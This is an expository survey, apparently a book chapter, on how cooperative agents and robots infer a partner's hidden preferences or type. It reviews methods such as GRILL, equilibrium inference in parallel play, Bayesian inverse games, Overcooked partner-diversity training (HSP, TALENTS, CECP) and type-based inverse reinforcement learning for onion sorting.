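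The GRILL method learns in two stages. First it imitates recorded behaviour, sorting short stretches of it into goals and learning how to reach each one. Then it uses reinforcement learning to decide which goal to pursue. The stages are separate because the way to reach an apple is the same for everyone, but whether to go for it depends on what both agents want. A variant, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the partner's actions. Neither version computes an explicit posterior or an equilibrium.

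Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared these with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with LIAM and OMG, two methods that learn a model of the partner. They trained each method 20 times on each of two tasks and tested every trained agent on 1,000 episodes for each degree of overlap. In the simpler task, an agent gets 1 for meeting its partner in a corner that it likes, or 0.2 for going to the centre alone, and it cannot leave once it has arrived. All the methods did well when the agents shared at least one goal, but much worse when they shared none, because the trained agents went to corners where no partner would join them. With no shared goals, PPO chose the correct square less than 30 per cent of the time.

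The payoffs encourage this mistake. Ignoring travel time, a corner has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the partner will join is above one in five. But the agents had little reason to be so unsure, because if the cue marks each goal as 1 or 0, noise at the level used would push a reading past the halfway point only about once in 80 times. The main experiments therefore tested the agents' ability to act on a partner's preferences more than their ability to infer them.

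The harder task was a version of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's foraging game with three kinds of fruit. GRILL earned clearly more than the three baselines at every degree of overlap, and over 90 per cent of the goals it pursued were worthwhile. The baselines often tried to collect fruit that was worth nothing to them. But when a partner was available, GRILL settled too often for fruit it could collect alone, slightly more often than the baselines did.

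Predicting the partner's actions became more valuable as the cue became less reliable. With the usual noise, GRILL-M earned 5.5 per cent more than GRILL in the foraging task. This advantage rose to 95.2 per cent with twenty times the noise variance, and to 142.6 per cent with no cue, when an agent could learn what its partner wanted only by watching the partner's actions.

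## Inferring which equilibrium a person is playing

In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) study a robot and a person who each move an object across the same table. Each has its own goal, and neither gains from the other's success. They share only the workspace and the need to coordinate their movements to keep out of each other's way, so this is not strictly a joint task. Psychologists use the term "parallel play" for young children who play beside each other instead of together.

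### The game at the table

The table is a simulated flat surface over which two jointed arms move. The robot's software controls one arm, and either a simulated person or a real person with a gamepad controls the other. An action in this game is a whole planned movement. Each time the robot plans, it samples seven routes for each arm, adds the option of staying still, and simulates all 64 combinations. Each agent's cost is the time its own movement takes, or infinity if the arms collide.

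This is a general-sum game, because the agents' objectives are neither identical nor directly opposed. Suppose each arm can take a direct route through the middle of the table or a longer one round the edge. Each cell gives the robot's time in seconds, then the person's.

| | Person goes direct | Person goes round |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes direct | Collision | 4.0, 7.1 |
| Robot goes round | 7.0, 4.1 | 7.0, 7.1 |

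The game has two pure Nash equilibria. In one, the robot goes direct and the person goes round, and in the other they do the reverse. Both are Pareto-optimal, since no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other. As with Anna and Ben's writing programs, the payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the agents will play. The arms collide if each agent acts on the equilibrium it prefers, and if both give way, one of them takes the long route unnecessarily.

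At least one pure equilibrium exists whenever the robot has a route to its goal. In that equilibrium, the robot takes its fastest route and the person takes the fastest route that avoids the robot, even if that means staying still. The robot cannot do better, and the person cannot go faster without a collision. Bansal and colleagues often found several equilibria. Their robot discards any equilibrium that is worse for both agents than another, then has to infer which of the remaining ones the person is playing.

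### A belief over equilibria

The robot assumes that it knows the person's costs. What it doesn't know is which equilibrium the person expects, so it gives each equilibrium a a probability:

p(a) ∝ p_n(a) · p_α(a).

The factor p_n represents a social norm, a rule that people follow and expect others to follow, such as letting the first car to arrive at a four-way stop leave first. An expert chooses the norm in advance. At the table it is

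p_n(a) ∝ exp(−λ_n · min_i c_i(a)),

where c_i(a) is agent i's cost. This favours the equilibrium that contains the lowest single cost, so the agent with the shortest clear path goes first.

Some people ignore the norm, and p_α represents this individual preference. It depends on a hidden variable θ with two values, one for equilibria that cost the robot less than the person and one for those that cost the person less. The robot starts with all equilibria equally likely and updates in three steps:

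1. It compares the movements so far, H, with each equilibrium a⁰ that it computed at the start. It sets p(a⁰ | H) ∝ exp(−λ_α · d(a⁰, H)), where d is the distance between the observed and planned movements.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the starting equilibria that favour each agent, which gives p(θ | H).
3. It divides the probability of each θ equally among the current equilibria that favour the same agent.

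The robot can't skip the first two steps and compare H with its current plans, because those plans all start from where the arms are now. It therefore carries over only its belief about whom the person's choice favours. The model assumes this preference stays the same throughout the interaction.

Bansal and colleagues set λ_n to 50 and λ_α to 10. In the example, the norm's values for the two equilibria are 4.0 and 4.1, which favours the robot going first by e⁵, or about 148 to 1. If the person heads straight for their object, and the movements so far are closer to the "person first" equilibrium by a distance of 0.6, that favours "person first" by e⁶, or about 403 to 1. If the direct routes still differ by 0.1 when the robot replans, the combined odds are about 2.7 to 1 that the person is going first, so the robot goes round. If the gap in distance had been 0.4, the odds would have been 2.7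 to 1 the other way. As the formula is written, H also includes the robot's own movements, so the robot makes "robot first" look more likely by setting off first.

The robot chooses the most probable equilibrium and carries out its part until the simulator detects a collision or it is time to replan. An agent using HBA would instead average over its belief. With infinite collision costs, averaging would make the robot give way almost every time, because even a tiny chance of a collision gives the direct route an infinite expected cost. But when the robot chooses the most probable equilibrium, it acts the same way whether it believes in that equilibrium with 51 or 99 per cent probability.

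### Simulated partners

Bansal and colleagues compared this robot with three others:

- The defensive robot chooses the route with the best worst case, and often waits for the person to finish.
- The selfish robot chooses the equilibrium that costs it the least.
- The norm-following robot chooses the equilibrium that the norm favours most.

The same three rules controlled the simulated people. In 30 trials, the experimenters chose the robots' partners and the objects' positions at random. The simulator stopped the arms whenever they were about to collide, and the experimenters counted these safety stops.

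The paper reports that inferring the equilibrium cut collisions by more than half compared with the best baseline and also reduced task time. That comparison must leave out the defensive robot, which had the fewest stops but took the longest. The selfish robot was much faster but had the most stops. The norm-following robot took about as long as the selfish one. The robot that inferred the equilibrium was marginally faster than both and had fewer stops.

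The test suited the method because the simulated people followed fixed rules, and the selfish and defensive ones correspond closely to the two values of θ. Safety stops carried no time penalty, which made the robots that caused many of them look better than they were.

### Six people with gamepads

In a pilot with four people, one person acted naturally throughout while partners tried being selfish or defensive. The total time was similar with both kinds of partner. It was also similar when the robot that inferred the equilibrium was paired with simulated selfish and defensive partners. Bansal and colleagues took this as a sign that the robot adapts as people do.

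Six other people then did six trials with each of three robots, in varying order. Trials with the defensive robot took 36.2 per cent longer than those with the selfish robot, though people finished their own part soonest with the defensive one. The robot that inferred the equilibrium was about as fast as the selfish one but had more safety stops than either of the others. Bansal and colleagues had predicted that it would have fewer than the selfish robot. The group was too small for significance tests, so the gain in speed and the extra stops could both be due to chance.

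The researchers suggest that people learned to avoid the simpler robots. Over the six trials, stops became rarer with the defensive and selfish robots, but rose and then levelled off with the robot that inferred the equilibrium. People can learn to wait for a robot that always goes first, but have more difficulty learning what a robot will do when its behaviour depends on what it has inferred about them. The robot could also act faster than a person with a gamepad, which made waiting for the selfish robot an easy solution.

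A reviewer of the paper by Bansal and colleagues asked whether people and robots necessarily reach an equilibrium when both are adapting. Another reviewer pointed out that the model treats each encounter as a single game, although people would meet the same robot repeatedly. Repeated games have many more equilibria, including ones in which the agents take turns to go first. A value of θ that always favours the same agent cannot represent turn-taking.

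### What the robot learns about the person

The robot learns who is likely to give way, but little about what the person wants. The same preference, to finish quickly without a collision, fits both equilibria. Someone who goes round may be following the norm, or may expect the robot to push ahead. If the person cared twice as much about time, all their costs in the table would double, but the equilibria would stay the same.

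As with Ben's silent choice of program, the robot could infer a preference only if it knew how likely people with different preferences are to choose each equilibrium. If hurried and relaxed people are equally likely to accept the "robot first" equilibrium, the robot learns nothing about whether a person is in a hurry by seeing them go round. It can't get these probabilities from the costs in the table, and even if it had them, several reward functions might fit the same behaviour.

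Bansal's later thesis trains varied policies and uses Nash equilibria to coordinate in a cooperative cooking task, according to Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Shray Bansal* (2023).

### Pairs pushing an object

Two people doing a joint task, such as moving a couch, may both know the goal without knowing each other's cost functions, as Shintre (2020) explains in *Experimental Analysis on Collaborative Human Behavior in a Physical Interaction Environment*. In *Bounded Rational Game-theoretical Modeling of Human Joint Actions with Incomplete Information*, Wang, Shintre and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people to push a virtual object together using hand controls with force feedback.

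A player's type in this model is a set of weights on features such as progress towards the goal and effort. Each player estimates the partner's weights, works out the Nash equilibria under that estimate, and expects the partner to follow the one that is best for the partner. The player then chooses a movement by softmax, which makes the player boundedly rational, since a fully rational player would always choose the best movement under the weights. The researchers fitted the weights to recordings afterwards by inverse optimal control, which is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, so nobody updated a belief during the task.

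The bounded model predicted the pairs' movements more accurately than the fully rational one. The fully rational model can't represent mistakes, so when people pushed badly, its estimate of how much they cared about reaching the goal tended to drop. Some of the bounded model's advantage may come from its extra parameter for each player, which makes it easier to fit. Pairs tended to finish closer to the goal when the player who moved first put in more effort than the other, though this correlation doesn't show that leadership caused the improvement.

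### A distribution over objectives

An inverse game starts with observed movements and looks for objectives under which those movements would be an equilibrium. Most earlier methods return a single estimate, the objectives that make the observations most probable. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps a posterior distribution over the objectives. According to *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Bayesian methods from 2020 and 2021 had already done this, but one required solving many games during the interaction and the other could represent only a single peak of probability.

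In the main test, a robot car meets another car at a crossing and doesn't know whether the other car will turn left or go straight. The hidden type θ is the other driver's goal position. Each driver's cost function depends on the distance to the goal, control effort and closeness to the other car. For any θ, a solver can compute an equilibrium, which gives the movements the robot should expect to see, apart from some noise. These predictions and the noise model give the likelihood for Bayes' rule, but calculating the posterior directly would take too long.

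Liu and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate it. One part of the network turns observed movements into a distribution over a few hidden numbers, and another turns samples of those numbers into possible goals. During training, the solver computes the equilibrium for each sampled goal, and training adjusts the network until the resulting movements match the observed ones. They used 560 simulated encounters, without labels for the drivers' true goals. Once trained, the network can draw 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds without the solver.

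The researchers ran 1,500 simulated trials. These are the collision rates when the other car turned left, counting as a collision any approach closer than those in trials where the robot knew the true goal:

| How the robot estimates the other driver's goal | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Uses the most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
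| Single best-fitting goal, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Single best-fitting goal, starting guess from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Draws a goal from the learned prior and ignores behaviour | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Most of the improvement comes from using the prior. Before the other car begins to turn, many goals fit its movements equally well, so the choice of best-fitting goal is almost arbitrary. Using the most probable goal in the posterior prevents most of the collisions, and planning for the whole posterior prevents most of the rest, though the robot is then somewhat more cautious than necessary when the other car goes straight. The prior was unusually good, because the training and test encounters drew goals from the same distribution.

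Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated single-lane road, where it had to infer a driver's desired speed. When a slower car blocked that driver, the posterior correctly stayed wide and close to the prior, because the driver's actual speed no longer revealed the desired speed. They also demonstrated the method at a crossing with four cars, but reported no collision rates there. Jain and colleagues later added camera images in a more realistic driving simulator. When the other car's colour indicated its goal, the collision rate in the harder case fell from 1.57 per cent to zero. Neither paper's experiments involved human drivers.

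The simulated drivers also chose their movements with the same kind of game solver as the robot. For each θ, that solver returns one equilibrium, even if the game has several. If a real driver played a different one, the robot might infer the wrong goal. Bansal and colleagues' robot could make the opposite mistake. It takes the person's goal as given, so it might interpret a movement towards some other goal as a sign of a preference about who goes first.

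## Overcooked partners with hidden rewards

An agent that learns by practising with partners that all have the same goal may also assume that a new partner has that goal. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found an example in Overcooked, a simplified two-player cooking game that researchers use to test cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pick it up with a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same points for each delivery.

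In the Distant Tomato kitchen, a soup made of three onions or three tomatoes is worth 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice overall.

The researchers trained an agent for this kitchen by fictitious co-play. First, several pairs of agents learn the game by self-play, in which the two cooks in each pair learn together. These agents go into a pool, along with earlier versions of themselves that stand in for less skilled players. Then a final agent trains with partners from the pool. Here every fully trained agent in the pool made only onion soup, because that scores best. When the final agent met a person who was filling a pot with tomatoes, it added onions and spoiled the soup.

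The pool contained partners with different habits and levels of skill, but they all had the same preference type.

### A game with one hidden reward

Yu and colleagues model the person who likes tomatoes with a hidden-utility Markov game, a Markov decision process with two players and two reward functions. The agent maximises the task reward R_t, which is the game's score, while the partner maximises a reward R_w that is hidden from the agent.

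Let J(π_a, π_w | R) be the expected discounted total of reward R when the agent follows policy π_a and the partner follows π_w. A pair of policies (π_a\*, π_w\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

J(π_a\*, π_w\* | R_w) ≥ J(π_a\*, π_w | R_w) for every π_w, and

J(π_a\*, π_w\* | R_t) ≥ J(π_a, π_w\* | R_t) for every π_a.

In other words, neither player gains by deviating. Each such game has a single R_w, so it describes one preference type. The agent faces uncertainty later, when it plays with a partner drawn from many of these games.

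### Any fixed policy fits some hidden reward

The paper's main lemma is that for any policy π that depends only on the current state, there is a hidden reward under which π is the partner's policy in some Nash equilibrium. This is trivially true under the definition above, because if R_w is zero everywhere, every policy is a best response for the partner. The published proof avoids this by giving each player a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to α times the entropy of its choice, so a partner with no other reward would pick actions at random.

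The proof first lets the agent play a best response to π. It then treats the agent as part of the kitchen and looks for a reward that makes π the partner's best policy. If π gives every action some probability, one reward that works is

R_w(s, a) = α · log π(a | s).

Suppose α is 1 and, in some state, π fetches a tomato with probability 0.9 and an onion with probability 0.1. The rewards are −0.11 for the tomato and −2.30 for the onion. Always fetching the tomato gives a reward of −0.11 and no bonus. Following π gives an average reward of −0.33 and a bonus of 0.33, for a total of 0, the highest possible.

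This reward describes what the partner does but doesn't explain why. The lemma therefore shows that a model with hidden rewards can represent any fixed policy, but not that people have such rewards. The proof also allows many different rewards for the same policy.

A second result extends the lemma to a population. For any mixture of fixed policies that people might use, there is a distribution of hidden rewards such that an agent trained with partners whose rewards are drawn from it scores almost as well with those people as any agent could. The result doesn't identify that distribution, so the designer still has to guess it.

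Neither result covers partners who adapt. The state of the kitchen includes the cooks' positions, what they hold and what is in the pots, but not their past actions. The lemma therefore excludes a partner who gives up on tomatoes after the agent has spoiled two soups, or one who gradually learns the agent's habits. *NestRL* (2026) studies mutual adaptation in Overcooked kitchens where neither cook can complete a recipe alone.

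### Rewards for events

The space of all possible hidden rewards is far too large to search. Yu and colleagues restrict it to rewards that are linear in game events:

R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = Σ_k w_k · φ_k(s, a_1, a_2).

Here φ_k indicates whether event k has just happened, such as somebody picking up a tomato, and w_k is the value the partner puts on it. One of the terms is the game's own reward for an order. Suppose a partner gets 10 for picking up a tomato, 10 for putting it in a pot and −10 for putting an onion in a pot, and gives the game's points a weight of 1. Making a tomato soup alone is worth 60 + 20 = 80 to this partner and making an onion soup alone is worth −30 + 20 = −10, so the partner will cook tomatoes however far away they are.

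In Distant Tomato, the researchers chose two or three possible weights for each of eleven reward terms, which makes 34,992 combinations. Some combinations describe partners who don't want the joint task done at all. The weight on the game's points is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a placement that spoils a soup can earn a reward of 10. Such partners may make the agent more robust, but they don't represent people who agree on the meal and differ over how to make it.

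The method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), then has five steps:

1. Draw 36 sets of weights at random.
2. For each set, train a partner on the hidden reward together with an agent that maximises the game's score, and keep the partner.
3. Select 18 partners whose behaviour differs as much as possible.
4. Add 18 partners that maximise the game's score. These come from maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), a variant of fictitious co-play that rewards variety within the pool.
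5. Train one final agent on the game's score, with partners drawn at random from the resulting 36.

To compare two partners in step 3, the algorithm counts how often each event happens in their games, divides each count by the highest count for that event, and adds up the differences. It starts the selection with one partner and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total difference between the selected partners.

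This matters because the pool serves as the agent's prior. If ten partners were near-copies, the agent would train as though their preference were ten times as common as any other. Without the selection step, the average score with models of human players fell from about 160 to 139 in one kitchen and from 107 to 84 in another. But leaving it out also reduced the share of score-maximising partners from a half to a third, which may explain some of the drop.

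### Inference without a posterior

The final agent receives no label for its partner. Its recurrent neural network carries information forward from earlier in the game and outputs only an action. The agent learns which responses to a partner's past behaviour lead to high scores, rather than calculating the probability of each type on a list as an agent using HBA does.

The best possible agent for this pool would score as well as one that started with a uniform prior over the 36 partners, updated it by Bayes' rule and planned ahead. The trained agent may score well below that. Because it doesn't output a posterior, an observer also cannot check what it has inferred about its partner.

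The agent also maximises the game's score and gives the partner's hidden reward no weight. It brings tomatoes to match its partner because a mixed soup is worth nothing, so matching raises the score. It would have no reason to accommodate a preference that did not affect the score, unlike the box-holding robot, which adopted the person's reward as its own.

In Distant Tomato, extra rewards encouraged the final agent to help with tomatoes. During training, it earned 10 for picking up a tomato when a partly filled pot held only tomatoes and its partner was not carrying one, and it lost 15 for starting a tomato soup. Yu and colleagues used such rewards with every method they compared, but an agent whose partners all make onion soup has few chances to earn the tomato bonus. HSP's success with tomatoes therefore depended on both these rewards and its varied pool of partners.

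### Models, scripts and people

The researchers compared HSP with fictitious co-play, MEP and TrajDiv, which trains the pool to produce different sequences of play. All four methods used pools of 36.

They first paired the agents with models trained to imitate recorded human games, which were available only for three kitchens without tomatoes. HSP scored about 3 and 7 per cent more than MEP in the two positions of one kitchen, and about the same or slightly less in the other two kitchens. These models were a weak test because their behaviour covered only a small part of the range of behaviour in the human recordings.

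The differences were much larger with scripted partners. One script only put tomatoes in pots, and wandered at random when it couldn't. In Distant Tomato, HSP scored 278 points with this partner, while the other methods scored between 16 and 23. With a script that spent half its time on tomatoes and half on deliveries, HSP scored 235 and the other methods at most 180. In some other kitchens, the best of the other methods did about as well as HSP. None of the scripts was in HSP's training pool, but they were built from the same kinds of events as its hidden rewards, so this test suited HSP.

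Sixty volunteers then took part, twelve in each of five kitchens. The researchers slowed the agents to roughly human speed. Participants first played freely with all four agents and ranked them by helpfulness. They preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher. Each participant then played 24 games, with instructions to score as much as possible. The table gives the average score over both starting positions.

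| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP had the lowest average score in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated it. The gap is less than one soup and scores varied widely, so this doesn't show that HSP was worse. People trying to score highly also have good reason to make onion soup, whatever their own preferences. But HSP responded better when someone used tomatoes. It added a correct tomato to a partly filled pot 1.41 times on average, which the other agents never did, and it made about half as many wrong placements.

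HSP's clear gains were in the other two kitchens. In Counter Circuit it passed more onions to the person across the middle counter, and in Many Orders it collected 5.6 soups from the middle pot on average, against 2.0 or fewer for the others. Both are efficient ways to play that can benefit people without unusual tastes. The scores are therefore stronger evidence for training with a wider range of partners than for the claim that the agent had worked out what each person preferred. The rankings from free play are better evidence on whether it had, since people could cook as they liked.

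### Preferences as a test

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later used event-based rewards to build partners for testing agents. It always includes the game's score in the partner's reward, so that the partner has a reason to cooperate, and limits how many other events carry weight. These partners are closer to preference types in a joint task than some in HSP's pool.

Very different partners may call for the same response. A cook who only carries dishes and one who only delivers soup may both need someone to fill the pots. The evaluation therefore uses partners whose best responses differ, and divides an agent's score with each partner by the score of an agent trained specially for that partner. Without this division, a partner who can't score much with anyone would make every agent look bad.

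In Wang and colleagues' study with people, HSP came first of five methods in Counter Circuit and third in Coordination Ring, much as in the original experiment. HSP had no clear advantage in a simulated football task, even though its training partners and the test partners were produced using similar kinds of reward. It reached 0.80 of the specially trained agents' performance, while the other four methods that use pools reached between 0.75 and 0.81, with overlapping margins of error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a designer has to think of the relevant events in advance and may miss some that matter to real partners.

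Agents trained only on the game's score still have trouble with partners who do only part of the job. *PopGen* (2026) tests them with a partner that plates and serves soup but never fetches an onion. An agent trained by self-play put no onions in the pot with this partner, so there was nothing to serve. The agent trained by the paper's method put in about five per game.

### Naming the partner's strategy

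Later work made the inference explicit. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes TALENTS, which learns a list of strategies from recorded games between trained agents. A neural network compresses each stretch of play into a few numbers that help predict the player's next actions. A clustering algorithm then groups similar stretches, and each group becomes a type. The types describe behaviour, so people with different preferences may belong to the same type.

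During training, the network generates partners from each cluster and the agent is given the cluster's label. With a new partner, it has to infer the label. It starts with equal weights on all K clusters and, after each action a, updates the weight of cluster c in two steps:

w_c ← w_c · p_c(a)^η / Σ_j w_j · p_j(a)^η

w_c ← (1 − α) · w_c + α / K.

Here p_c(a) is the probability of the action under cluster c, and η controls how quickly the weights change. If η is 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step gives every cluster a small share of the total, in case the partner changes strategy. With ten clusters and α = 0.1, no weight can fall below 0.01. The agent then acts on the cluster with the highest weight.

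Li and colleagues tested TALENTS with 12 new partners trained on event-based rewards. TALENTS averaged 431 points over four kitchens, compared with 323 for GAMMA, which also generates training partners but doesn't sort them into types, and 195 for agents trained directly against pools. But in a kitchen where each cook could do only certain steps, TALENTS scored 28 and the pool-trained agents scored 70. The researchers suggest that preparing for many kinds of partner, including uncooperative ones, is less useful when the division of work is fixed.

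They also recruited 119 people, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either of the other agents, and people rated it higher than the pool-trained agent for fluency and trust. HSP was not compared separately, and only one of the three pools averaged to get 195 contained partners with varied event rewards, so the results don't show how much explicit inference adds to a pool like HSP's.

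The longer version of the paper, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), presents the learned clusters as an improvement on methods that need a limited or hand-made list of strategies. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) studies kitchens where the agent sees only part of the room. It trains a separate belief module to predict the partner's position and future actions and tests the agent with event-preference partners.

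### Letting people set the weights

A person could also state a preference instead of leaving the agent to infer it. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) trains a single agent whose reward includes weights for delivering soup, putting onions in pots and plating. The weights change at random from game to game and the agent can see them, so it learns a different way of playing for each combination. People can then tell it to do more or less of something. This lets them express preferences about the partner's share of the work, which the dishwasher robot's model left out.

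In a first experiment, 59 people compared this agent, with all its weights at zero, to one trained by ordinary self-play, without seeing the controls. Teams with the adjustable agent scored significantly more in four of five kitchens, and people generally preferred it in those four. In the fifth, the weighted actions all belonged to one cook's position, so varying the weights did little to vary the partners.

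In a second experiment, 116 people played with an agent whose settings they could choose, one whose fixed settings they could see, and one whose settings were hidden. With the team's score held constant, people rated the agent they controlled as more predictable, effective and enjoyable than the one with hidden settings. They also rated it as more effective and enjoyable than the one with visible, fixed settings, but no more predictable. Most chose the controllable agent for their final round. When people thought an agent had not followed its settings, the controllable agent lost more of its appeal than the fixed one did.

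Many participants didn't choose the settings with the highest average score. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage either onions or deliveries and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. But people had used the controls for only three earlier rounds in each kitchen, so some may not have known which settings scored best. The experiment still supports HSP's premise that a person's choices in the game may not maximise the score. McDonald and Gonzalez compared the adjustable agent only with self-play, so their results don't show whether it outperforms HSP or TALENTS.

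### Changing the kitchen as well

HSP trains a separate agent for each kitchen and tests it in the same one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary both the partner and the kitchen in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, CECP, trains a group of partners by self-play in thousands of computer-generated kitchens, then trains a final agent with those partners in the same range of kitchens. The final agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

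The researchers kept the five standard Overcooked kitchens out of CECP's training. In two of them, 73 people each played one game with CECP and one with each of five other agents. CECP's average score was significantly higher than every other agent's, although four of those agents had trained in those kitchens. People also rated CECP the most adaptable and found it less frustrating and less often in their way.

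CECP's partners all learned to maximise the game's score, so they differ in skill and habits, such as which way they walk round the kitchen, but not in preference. By one measure they were slightly less varied than the partners in three competing pools. CECP's success therefore suggests that practice in many kitchens can compensate for less varied partners, at least when everyone wants the same soup. The comparison did not include HSP, and neither kitchen in the human study offered a choice between onions and tomatoes.

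Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of inference inside the network. A simple classifier could predict from the agent's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When they applied the same classifier to games with people, its estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players reported. An agent can therefore hold usable information about its partner even if it doesn't output a posterior. The information here was about skill, and testing whether the network also records preferences would first require training it with partners who want different things.

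## Partners whose type changes during the task

Most of the robots and agents described so far treat the partner's type as fixed. Nikolaidis and colleagues, for example, assumed that a person's working style stayed the same throughout each demonstration. But people tire, recover, lose trust in a machine and change their minds, so a robot that has observed someone working for an hour may assign a high probability to a type that the person no longer has.

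### The cost of assuming a fixed type

Suppose a person and a robot sort onions on a conveyor belt. At each step, the person pauses with probability 0.2 if she is rested and 0.8 if she is tired. Each pause multiplies the odds that she is tired by 4, and each step of work divides them by 4. If the robot starts with even odds and she works for ten steps in a row, the odds that she is rested rise to about a million to one. If she then tires and pauses at every step, it takes ten pauses to return the robot's odds to even and an eleventh to make them favor her being tired.

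A robot that assumes a fixed type thus needs about as much evidence to reverse its belief as it had collected before the switch. The alternative is to allow for a switch between observations. If the robot thinks she changes type with probability s at each step, it replaces its belief b that she is tired with

(1 − s) · b + s · (1 − b)

before applying Bayes' rule to her next action. The table shows the belief that she is tired after ten steps of work and then a run of pauses.

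| Pauses in a row | Fixed type | Switching probability of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.00002 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With the switching probability s, the robot needs only two pauses instead of eleven to conclude that she is tired. But a rested person also sometimes pauses twice in a row, and the robot will then wrongly conclude that she is tired. It can also never be more than about 98 per cent sure that she is rested. A smaller s causes fewer false alarms, but the robot takes longer to notice that she is tired. At 0.001, it needs five pauses. At 0.5, its estimate depends only on her latest action.

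TALENTS, the Overcooked agent, uses the same correction. With two clusters and α = 0.1, the second step of its update is the formula above with s = 0.05.

### A team model with changing types

Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration using Type-Based IRL*, build changes of type into a model of the whole team, the type-based decentralised Markov decision process (TB-DecMDP). The fullest account is in a doctoral dissertation by Sengadu Suresh (2024), *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The model consists of:

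- a set of agents, each with its own actions;
- a local state for each agent, which combines the shared state of the task with private attributes, including the agent's own type;
- the probabilities of moving from one joint state to another;
- one reward function that all the agents share;
- each agent's model of the others, made up of their possible types, a belief about their current types and a type transition function F.

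As in Harsanyi's games, each agent knows its own type and chooses an action based on its local state and its belief about the others. But here types can change during play, and all agents have the same payoffs.

For two agents, the dissertation gives the belief update as

b′(θ′) = β · Σ_θ F(θ′ | a, θ) · b(θ),

where a is the partner's latest action, θ and θ′ are the partner's types before and after it, and β rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The calculation for the tired sorter used two separate quantities, the likelihood of a pause and the probability of a switch. Here F has to supply both. If F is only the probability of the next type given the present type and the action, as the notation suggests, the formula leaves out what the action reveals about the present type. A pause would then tell the robot nothing unless pausing itself made a change of type more likely. A full update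 would multiply each term by P(a | θ), the likelihood of the action.

In the main example, a tired sorter wants the same onions in the same bin as before but does less of the work, so fatigue is not a preference type. Trust, which Sengadu Suresh and colleagues also mention, is closer to a belief about the robot, though it may affect which jobs a person is willing to hand over. The type does determine what the person wants in the dissertation's proposed smart home, which detects whether someone feels hot or cold. But because all the agents share one reward, the model cannot represent a partner who begins to pursue her own goals halfway through the task. Sengadu Suresh leaves that case to future work.

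The model also assumes that the robot's actions, which do not enter F, have no effect on how a person's type changes. It therefore cannot represent a person who loses trust because the robot keeps getting in her way. This simplification is more reasonable for fatigue over a short period than for trust.

### Learning from a team that rests and recovers

The learning algorithm, TB-DecAIRL, is a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with records of two experts working together, including each expert's type at every step, and then trains several neural networks:

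1. A belief module turns each expert's actions into a belief that the other could have held about her type.
2. A discriminator learns to distinguish the experts' combinations of state, belief and action from those produced by the current policies. Its output D is the probability that a combination came from the experts.
3. The policies learn to collect the reward log D − log(1 − D), after which the discriminator trains again on their new behaviour.

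An action receives a reward of 1.39 if the discriminator gives it an 80 per cent chance of being an expert's, and 0 if it gives it a 50 per cent chance. The same action can receive different rewards because the discriminator also takes the belief about the partner as an input. In the onion records, one expert speeds up while the other rests, so speeding up looks like expert behaviour when the partner is probably tired, but not when she is working.

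The box-holding robot had a separate reward function for each group of people. TB-DecAIRL instead learns one function whose value depends on the types, so the reward for an action can change during a task. It also learns a separate policy for each agent that uses only that agent's local state and belief, although a single network evaluates how the team is doing during training. The algorithm improves both policies for the same reward, as a designer might do for the two firefighters, rather than solving for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

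The dissertation proves that if the discriminator's errors are small, the learned reward explains the demonstrations almost as well as the experts' true reward. The proof assumes that each change in belief is smaller than the last by at least a constant factor, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden switch. In the table above, for example, the belief hardly moves while the person works, then rises by 0.20 after the first pause and by 0.35 after the second.

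### Sorting onions with a tired partner

In the experiment, a person and a robot arm stand on opposite sides of a conveyor. Their job is to throw away onions with visible blemishes, pick up the others for a closer look, and return only the good ones. A tired person stops working until she recovers. The robot can then switch to a faster mode, which uses more energy and would be riskier if the person were active.

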